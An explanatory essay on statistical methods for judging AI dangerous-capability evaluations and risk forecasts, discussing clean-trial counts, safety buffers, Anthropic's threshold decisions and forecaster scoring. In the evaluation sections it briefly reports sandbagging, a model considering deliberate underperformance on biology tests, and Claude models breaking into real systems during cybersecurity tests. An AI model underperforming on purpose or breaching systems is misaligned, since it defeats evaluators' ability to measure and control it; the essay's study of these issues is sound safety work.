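Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations they can't fully count by comparing two samples, and the same method can estimate how many misuse attempts went undetected. Suppose two independent detectors find 60 and 50 attempts, with 30 in common. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so it probably finds about half of all attempts. Since it found 50, the total is probably near 100. Together the detectors found 80, so about 20 remain undiscovered. If both tend to miss the same attempts, the true total is higher than this estimate, so the two detectors should work as differently as possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier disagreed more than two separate classifiers did, which makes a probe and a classifier the better pair.

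## Deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability

A capability finding concerns one model at a time, unlike a misuse detector, which classifies millions of exchanges. As in medical diagnosis, the developer starts with a prior probability that the model is dangerous, runs fallible tests, and must then decide, while still uncertain, whether to add stronger safeguards. With R at 1,000, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%.

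Developers seldom publish that probability. They usually report whether a model has crossed a threshold, and "not crossed" can mean either that the tests did not show the capability or that they showed its absence. The first is far easier to establish. A model that completes a dangerous task can certainly do it, so successes set a lower bound on capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. Failures set a useful upper bound only if there are many of them and the tests were good.

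### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. After *n* attempts with no successes, the upper bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% or higher with the same confidence takes 2,995 attempts with no successes.

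A success rate of 0.1% can still be dangerous, because attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who can try 1,000 times and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test, with the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The evaluator names an unacceptable success rate and assumes that the model's rate is at least that high. The evaluator may call the capability absent only if so few successes would be very unlikely under that assumption.

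Requiring no successes at all causes false alarms. If the limit is a success rate of 0.1%, a model with a true rate of 0.01% would still succeed at least once in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time. An evaluator who runs about 4,700 trials can allow one success and be just as confident that the true rate is below the limit, and would wrongly flag this model about 8% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential test, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. An evaluator can't get the same reduction by running the ordinary test and stopping when the results look good, because each extra look adds a chance of a wrong all-clear. Testing several capabilities at once also raises the chance of error. With the simplest correction,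 an evaluator who tests five capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them must hold the chance for each one to 1%. That raises the requirement for each capability from 2,995 clean trials to 4,603.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. One of them, AdvBench, has 520. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of getting through a suite of that size without a failure, but at a rate of 1% the chance would be only 0.5%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% rate and weak evidence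 against a 0.1% rate.

### How many trials the cost ratio demands

The 95% standard is a convention that ignores how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Kaur instead derives the standard from R, the ratio of the two harms. At the alarm threshold, the odds of danger are 1 to R, so the evaluator needs enough clean trials to bring the odds down to that level.

Suppose the prior probability of danger is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and R is 1,000. A clean record must then divide the odds by about 10.1. If a dangerous model would succeed in 0.1% of attempts and a harmless one never would, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.999, so 2,312 failures in a row are enough to reach that reduction. The first 100 would reduce the probability only from 1% to 0.91%.

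| Prior probability of danger | Clean trials needed, R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,312 | 4,613 | 9,216 |
| 10% | 4,709 | 7,010 | 11,613 |
| 50% | 6,905 | 9,206 | 13,809 |

The number of trials required grows only with the logarithm of R, so multiplying R by 1,000 adds about 6,900 trials. The success rate matters much more. If a dangerous model would succeed in only 0.01% of attempts, every figure in the table is about ten times larger. Kaur's own examples require even more trials at the same success rate, because they compare a dangerous model with one that does the same harm half as often. In that comparison, a regulator who starts from even odds with R at 100 needs 915 clean trials if the dangerous model's success rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

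All these figures assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of close variants. If each family has 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. When an expert tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, Kaur counts them as one trial.

That one trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. At a prior of 1% and R = 1,000, one such campaign is equivalent to the 90% accurate test that had no value, but two independent campaigns would justify an all-clear if both failed.

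To know that a campaign's success rate is 90%, the evaluator has to try it on a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

### Errors that more trials cannot cure

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates to real use. Extra trials reduce the random error in measuring performance, but they don't correct for a poor proxy or a model that isn't performing at its best.

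Suppose there is a chance *s* that a dangerous model would fail every trial, however many the evaluator ran. A clean record can then divide the odds of danger by at most 1/*s*. With a prior of 1% and R at 1,000, the evaluator needs to divide the odds by 10.1 to justify an all-clear, so no number of trials is enough if *s* is above 9.9%. At R = 10,000, no number is enough if *s* is above 1%.

One reason a dangerous model might pass an evaluation is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator fails to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, on designing RNA sequences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did better on nearly every measure when it had reports of eight earlier attempts and higher limits on time and text. The first results were therefore not an upper bound on its ability. A determined user might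 find further improvements that the evaluator did not think of.

A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that tests of dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A positive control gives little protection against sandbagging, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the control.

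The proxy task may also differ from the real harm. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators might instead use a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

The research group Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) examined such proxies at eight AI companies. It found that models already scored close to the maximum on most of the published biology benchmarks, and that companies described their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic set a danger level at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, without explaining whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the companies had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

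Epoch AI also found that the tests barely covered laboratory skill and access to equipment, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to building a weapon. That gap could make a harmless model look dangerous. Epoch AI considers a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. For a reader with a high R, an ambiguous score is still a reason to raise an alarm.

### Safety buffers

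A developer can allow for some of these errors by setting the alarm threshold below the dangerous level of capability. The gap between the two levels is a safety buffer. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a finding that a model lacks a capability is conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety, because better software around a model can make it more capable after release. A buffer also helps because developers can't test constantly, so a model may become dangerous between tests.

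Suppose danger begins at a true score of 80, and measured scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5.

| Raise the alarm at a measured score of | Chance of missing a model at 80 | Chance of flagging a model at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (no buffer) | 50% | 16% |
| 71.8 | 5% | 74% |
| 64.5 | 0.1% | 98% |

The last row has a buffer of 3.1 standard errors, the margin that Jiang and Yang's rule for approving factory processes requires when R is 1,000. With this buffer, a developer almost never misses a model that has just become dangerous, but flags nearly every model at 75, which is below the dangerous level. If scores rise by two points a month and tests are three months apart, the developer should add another six points to the buffer.

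Testing more often would shrink that addition. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how a testing programme should divide its effort as AI improves. It recommends balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe capabilities, which limits the delay in detecting that a model has crossed a threshold.

A large buffer makes sense if the response to an alarm is minor and easy to reverse, but it is harder to defend if every alarm means withholding a useful model.

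### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5

In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy treated unresolved cases as alarms. According to Anthropic, the company had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed it. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at some proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from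 that of any model they had tested. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the need for it and wanted to gain experience with the safeguards before they became essential.

At R = 1,000, a probability of 0.1% would have been enough to justify this decision. A false alarm would have done only modest harm, because the new classifiers blocked a narrow range of content and Anthropic could remove them if later tests cleared the model. Epoch AI thought the evidence that chatbots could help amateurs build biological weapons was weak, but judged the decision largely justified because the tests could not rule out the possibility. Anthropic paired this alarm with a reassurance in the same release, determining that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

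The decision about Mythos 5 in June 2026 was closer. Anthropic's higher biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. The strongest sign of this capability came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

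Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Mythos 5 also showed weaknesses. It rarely came up with new ideas, and it carried out plans even after noticing their flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Despite that conclusion, it put strict new biology classifiers on Fable 5, the public version. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged CB-2 unmet "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards.

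These safeguards were a sensible response to a finding that Anthropic doubted. But because the finding did not determine the response, someone who read only "not crossed" would have learned little about what Anthropic believed or did.

### Why end-state thresholds favour reassurance

CB-2 describes a model that can replace a specialist throughout the process, from designing a weapon to using it. Showing that a model has crossed such a threshold requires evidence about the whole process, but an evaluator can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one step that the model handles badly or that nobody could test. Because ethical limits on testing will always leave some steps untested, even an honest evaluator will tend to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

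Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and the evaluator gives the model an 80% chance of managing each one. If the steps are independent, the model has a 33% chance of managing all five. "Not crossed" is more likely to be correct, but 33% is more than 300 times the alarm threshold at R = 1,000. If the chance for each step were 25%, the overall chance would be about 0.1%, almost exactly at the threshold. The true figure is probably higher, because a model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others.

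If a model fails at one step of an attack, that is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, provided the step is necessary and the model really cannot do it. But a malicious user may already know how to do that step or get help with it elsewhere. If the model can do every other step and false reassurance is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (R = 1,000), an evaluator who relies on that one gap should be about 99.9% sure that it will stop an attack.

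One proposed remedy is to keep the end-state thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much an expert has to correct the model's work, or how much time the model saves in an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The developer would commit to the levels and the responses before seeing the results. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards, and a developer that did not want to add them would have to explain why. For Mythos 5, a level such as "generalists with the model match specialists" would probably have triggered the biology classifiers automatically.

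Intermediate levels would cause more false alarms. Someone would still have to decide where to set them, and the measurements would still be proxies. Intermediate levels would suit a developer with several possible responses, since each level could trigger a different one.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, broadly defined as doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Ruling out dangerous levels of research ability had been getting harder for some time. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out an earlier threshold in this area took more subjective assessments than it would like. It chose to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed that threshold.

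In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the acceleration threshold. The company had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, at least one of that summer's negative findings was a miss, though it had no catastrophic results.

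On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended stock-market filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the declaration concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

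Acting on expectation makes sense for this danger because a doubling is visible only after it has lasted a while, and an alarm raised then leaves less time to prevent harm. But a finding about future models is a forecast, and others can score it only if it has a date and a probability. For example, Anthropic could give the probability that AI will have doubled its pace of progress by the end of 2027. If that date passed without a doubling, the declaration would count as a false alarm.

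METR's review of a different risk shows how a finding can be right without enough evidence behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

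That last doubt is about sensitivity. If a dangerous model would probably have received the same favourable report, the report should hardly change anyone's estimate. METR's own reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

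### A score sheet for capability findings

To make findings scorable, a developer should record the following before release. The example is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, as defined in the current policy |
| Finding and response | Not crossed; release with ordinary safeguards |
| Probability of danger | 0.8% before testing, 0.04% after |
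| Cost ratio and alarm threshold | R = 1,000, *t* = 0.1% |
| Test result | No successes; the same procedure exposed the capability in 19 of 20 runs on a positive control |
| What would count as a miss | Within a year, better elicitation passes the test, an uplift trial shows that novices succeed, or an incident reveals the capability |
| Re-testing | By an outside evaluator after six and twelve months |

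Readers can use the sheet to make one check before any outcome is known. If the stated probability is above *t* and the developer has added no safeguards, the decision is wrong by the developer's own figures. Anthropic gave no probability for Mythos 5 and CB-2, but its judgement was so close to the border that the implied probability was surely well above 0.1%. At R = 1,000, adding safeguards was therefore right even if the model never crossed the threshold.

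The sheet should also fix the definition of the capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that the company had changed its safety policy's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons since its previous risk report. A grader should judge each finding by the definition in force when the developer reported the finding. Otherwise, a later change in the definition could turn a miss into a correct finding.

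Once the outcomes are known, each miss adds R points to a developer's score and each false alarm adds 1, so lower scores are better. Suppose R is 1,000 and two developers each test the same 40 models, one of which re-testing shows to be dangerous. The first developer cleared all 40 and scores 1,000. The second raised the alarm for 15, including the dangerous one, and scores 14. Raising the alarm for every model would have scored 39, so the second developer's tests were useful.

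These totals are fair only if someone looks equally hard for both kinds of error. A developer that has added safeguards to a model has little reason to check whether they were needed, and a developer that has cleared a model may prefer not to find out that it was wrong. An outside evaluator should therefore re-test a random sample of both groups of models. The uplift trials also need enough participants to be informative. In one of Anthropic's trials for Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and only three worked without it.

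Incidents also come to light only if someone searches for them. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A developer that had closed its score sheet in July would have recorded one incident too few. Each sheet should therefore state how thoroughly the developer searched and stay open until the re-tests are complete.

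## Judging risk forecasts when the events are rare

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for not warning the public, and in October 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial to illustrate how people usually grade forecasts of disaster, which is to wait for a disaster and then ask who predicted it. Forecasters who expect this treatment do best by always predicting disaster, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

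### Grading only the disasters

Suppose two forecasters assess 10,000 deployments of AI systems, ten of which end in disaster. The careful forecaster puts the risk of disaster at 1% for 900 deployments, nine of which go wrong, and at 0.01% for the other 9,100, one of which does. The alarmist puts the risk at 90% for every deployment. For comparison, the table includes a third forecaster who always gives the base rate of 0.1%.

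| Forecaster | Mean Brier score, ten disasters only | Mean Brier score, all cases | Total decision loss at R = 1,000, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.982 | 0.00099 | 1,891 |
| Alarmist | 0.010 | 0.809 | 9,990 |
| Base rate | 0.998 | 0.00100 | 9,990 |

Grading only the disasters makes the alarmist look almost perfect and the careful forecaster almost useless. Grading every case reverses the ranking, but the ordinary Brier score still barely distinguishes the careful forecaster from one who always predicts the base rate. The decision loss at the reader's own threshold distinguishes them easily.

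The alarmist and the base rate tie in the last column because both lead a reader with R at 1,000 to raise an alarm in every case. For a reader with R at 100, the alarmist still produces a loss of 9,990, while the base rate leads the reader to raise no alarms, which produces a loss of 1,000. The remedy is therefore to grade all cases with a proper score that gives weight to the range of thresholds readers might use.

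Scoring only the cases where harm occurred is the extreme form of the multiplied penalty for misses discussed earlier. Forecasters then maximize their expected score by reporting 100% whenever they think the probability of harm is above zero. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that they can also exaggerate safely until something terrible happens, because nobody checks their forecasts before then.

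Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with a quantity that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. When the outcomes were easier to predict, the good forecaster did better even on the highest 5%. Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is therefore most misleading where evidence is weak, as it is for AI catastrophe.

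A grader who can check only some cases should select them by the forecast, not the outcome. For example, the grader could look up every event to which a forecaster gave a probability above 1%. If the forecaster is calibrated, the share of those events that happened will be close to the average probability the forecaster gave them.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is 1%. By the rule of three, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them happens.

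| Events among 300 | Chance if 0.1% is right | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| One | 22% | 15% |
| Two or more | 4% | 80% |

A record of 300 forecasts with no event is therefore fairly good evidence against a tenfold underestimate. A record of 100 with no event is weak evidence, because it would occur 37% of the time even if the true rate were 1%. Detecting a twofold underestimate is much harder, because if the true rate were 0.2%, about 1,500 forecasts would have a 5% chance of containing no event.

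A single disaster among the 300 forecasts is more likely if the rate is 0.1% than if it is 1%, so it slightly favours the forecaster, though newspapers would probably treat it as evidence that the forecaster was wrong.

The error can do substantial harm long before anyone detects it. A reader with R at 500 has a threshold of 0.2%, and so raises no alarm at a forecast of 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, the expected harm from missed events over the 300 events equals that of 1,500 false alarms, whereas raising an alarm every time would have led to an expected 297 false alarms.

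As with test prompts, related cases provide far less evidence than independent ones. One hidden flaw could affect 300 deployments of the same model.

Weighting a score towards low thresholds doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to tell which forecaster is better. In simulations with about five observations in the extreme region, Lerch and colleagues found that tests using ordinary log loss identified the better forecaster about as well as tests using weighted scores. They explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, by which the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. The difference between two forecasters' total log losses is the logarithm of that ratio. A grader can therefore use log loss to test whether one forecaster is really better, and a weighted score to measure how much the difference matters to a particular reader.

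### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram shows which forecaster serves readers best at each alarm threshold. The horizontal axis is the threshold, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the average decision loss, with the costs of a false alarm and a false reassurance scaled to add up to 1. Each forecaster has one curve, and lower is better. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s.

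If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every reader and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the better forecaster for a given reader is the one whose curve is lower at that reader's threshold, 1/(1 + R). The area under a curve is half the Brier score, so a forecaster can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse at a reader's threshold.

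An earlier example involved 100 models, 90 with a true risk of 1% and ten with a true risk of 50%. Forecaster A reported 0.01% and 50% for the two groups, and forecaster B reported 1% and 55%. Their curves have these expected heights:

| Threshold | R | Height of A's curve | Height of B's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0131 | 0.0131 |
| 52% | 0.9 | 0.0283 | 0.0303 |

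The curves coincide except between 0.01% and 1%, where B is better, and between 50% and 55%, where A is better. On a linear axis, the first interval is almost too narrow to see, so a diagram for severe risks should space the thresholds by log odds.

Forecasters' loss curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues plotted the losses of ten invented forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but another did best between 2% and 4%, the range that suits readers with R between 24 and 49.

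Sampling error can also produce a gap or a crossing, so the diagram should show confidence bands. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of recession risk from a survey of professional forecasters and from a statistical model over 186 quarters. The professionals had the lower loss at every threshold, but the evidence that they were really better was clear only at low thresholds.

### What forecasters expected of AI

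The best-known record of AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

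| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But judging them only on these four surprises would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, since anyone who always expected rapid progress would look good in the table. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

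In both groups, individual members failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change scores well on such questions but would miss every disaster.

The olympiad forecasts look worse under some scores than others. Suppose a developer would start its safety work earlier if it thought a gold medal was likely enough. Failing to prepare then counts as a miss. One false alarm counts as one unit of decision loss.

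| Measure | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Log loss | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Decision loss at R = 9 (threshold 10%) | 9 | 9 |
| Decision loss at R = 19 (threshold 5%) | 19 | 0 |
| Decision loss at R = 1,000 (threshold 0.1%) | 0 | 0 |

Both Brier scores are very poor, but neither forecast would have misled a developer with R at 1,000, who would have prepared at 2.3%. If the superforecasters had forecast 0.05% instead, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.955 to 0.999, but that developer would not have prepared and would have lost 1,000.

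### Wrong about speed or wrong about danger?

An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics harms nobody, so underestimating the chance of it isn't in itself false reassurance. It becomes false reassurance if a danger depends on that capability and people delay precautions because they expect it to come later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how this can happen. The median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

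The experts were wrong about timing, which matters to readers whose threshold for raising the alarm is between 0.3% and 1.5% (an R between about 66 and 332). These readers would have stayed silent at a risk of 0.3% but should have raised the alarm at 1.5%. A reader with an R of 1,000 should have raised it in either case. The experts also thought precautions could undo most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if models also had stronger safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory.

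Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts from 77 people:

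| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successes without the models and four with them, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But 5.2% is far below the forecast of 27%, and this time the superforecasters were closer than the specialists. In a follow-up survey, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

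Together, these studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests but overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help novices in a laboratory. They show that test scores and practical dangers need separate forecasts, and that results for 2025 models soon become a poor guide to current ones. They don't show that forecasters generally give false reassurance about danger.

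In the institute's later panel, LEAP, the median superforecaster thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by the end of 2050 slightly more likely than the median expert did, so the panel doesn't support the idea that superforecasters always see less danger than experts.

### AI forecasters and the questions they don't answer

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

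The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with either team being about six points better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete on social and political questions. When he wrote the later piece, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

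These results are better evidence than those from the many papers that test models on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leaked information about the outcome as one reason to distrust such tests. Even live benchmarks can make forecasters look more skilled than they are by supplying a good answer to copy. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters seldom have a useful market price to copy when the event is an unprecedented AI disaster.

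None of this shows how well AI forecasts probabilities below 1%. Suppose two bots answer 300 questions and give the same forecasts on 290 of them. The other ten questions are about events that each have a true probability of 0.5%. One bot gives that probability, and the other gives 0.05%. There is a 95% chance that none of the ten events happens, in which case the bot that gave 0.05% scores slightly better. But a reader with R at 1,000 who follows that bot would raise no alarm about any of the ten events, for an expected loss equal to 50 false alarms. Following the accurate bot would reduce the expected loss to about ten.

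A developer who wants to rely on AI forecasts of severe risks should collect many hundreds of unlikely events, such as industrial accidents or sudden bankruptcies, and score the AI forecasters on those alone. Good results would still not show whether the skill carries over to AI risk.

### Events that nobody can score

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts that predicted it. Anyone who scores extinction forecasts will do so in a world where extinction hasn't happened, so a forecast of zero will score best. This reverses the forecaster's dilemma by rewarding whoever always gives reassurance. Forecasts about 2100 may eventually get a score, but not in time to guide decisions made now.

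**Proxy questions** ask about related events that will resolve sooner. LEAP uses them to study the fear that AI will speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey about AI research, technology companies' hiring and the building of large data centres. Proxies help only if people who forecast them well also tend to forecast the question of interest well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so it couldn't be used to decide whose estimates to trust. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

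**Consistency checks** test whether a person's forecasts can all be true together. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2030. If someone puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches virologists, they can't also put the chance of AI matching virologists above 20%. At 20%, that scenario already contributes the full 0.3%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%.

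Another check is whether people update as they said they would. The biology experts' forecasts implied a risk of 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel after o3 had done so, the median was still 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to doubt the fivefold increase. Parry and colleagues' panel also forecast that the median outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial showed that language models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. Surveying the same people after such a trial could test whether they update by that much.

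Passing these checks is no proof of accuracy. A forecaster who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero is perfectly consistent.

**Reciprocal scoring** rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-term questions, and in a study of Covid-19 policies it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say, such as looking up a published median. The superforecasters' published median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. A new participant who believes the risk is 3% but expects colleagues to repeat the published figure will score best by repeating it too, even if that figure is falsely reassuring.

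### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- Past cases can supply a base rate, as they do for car insurance, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
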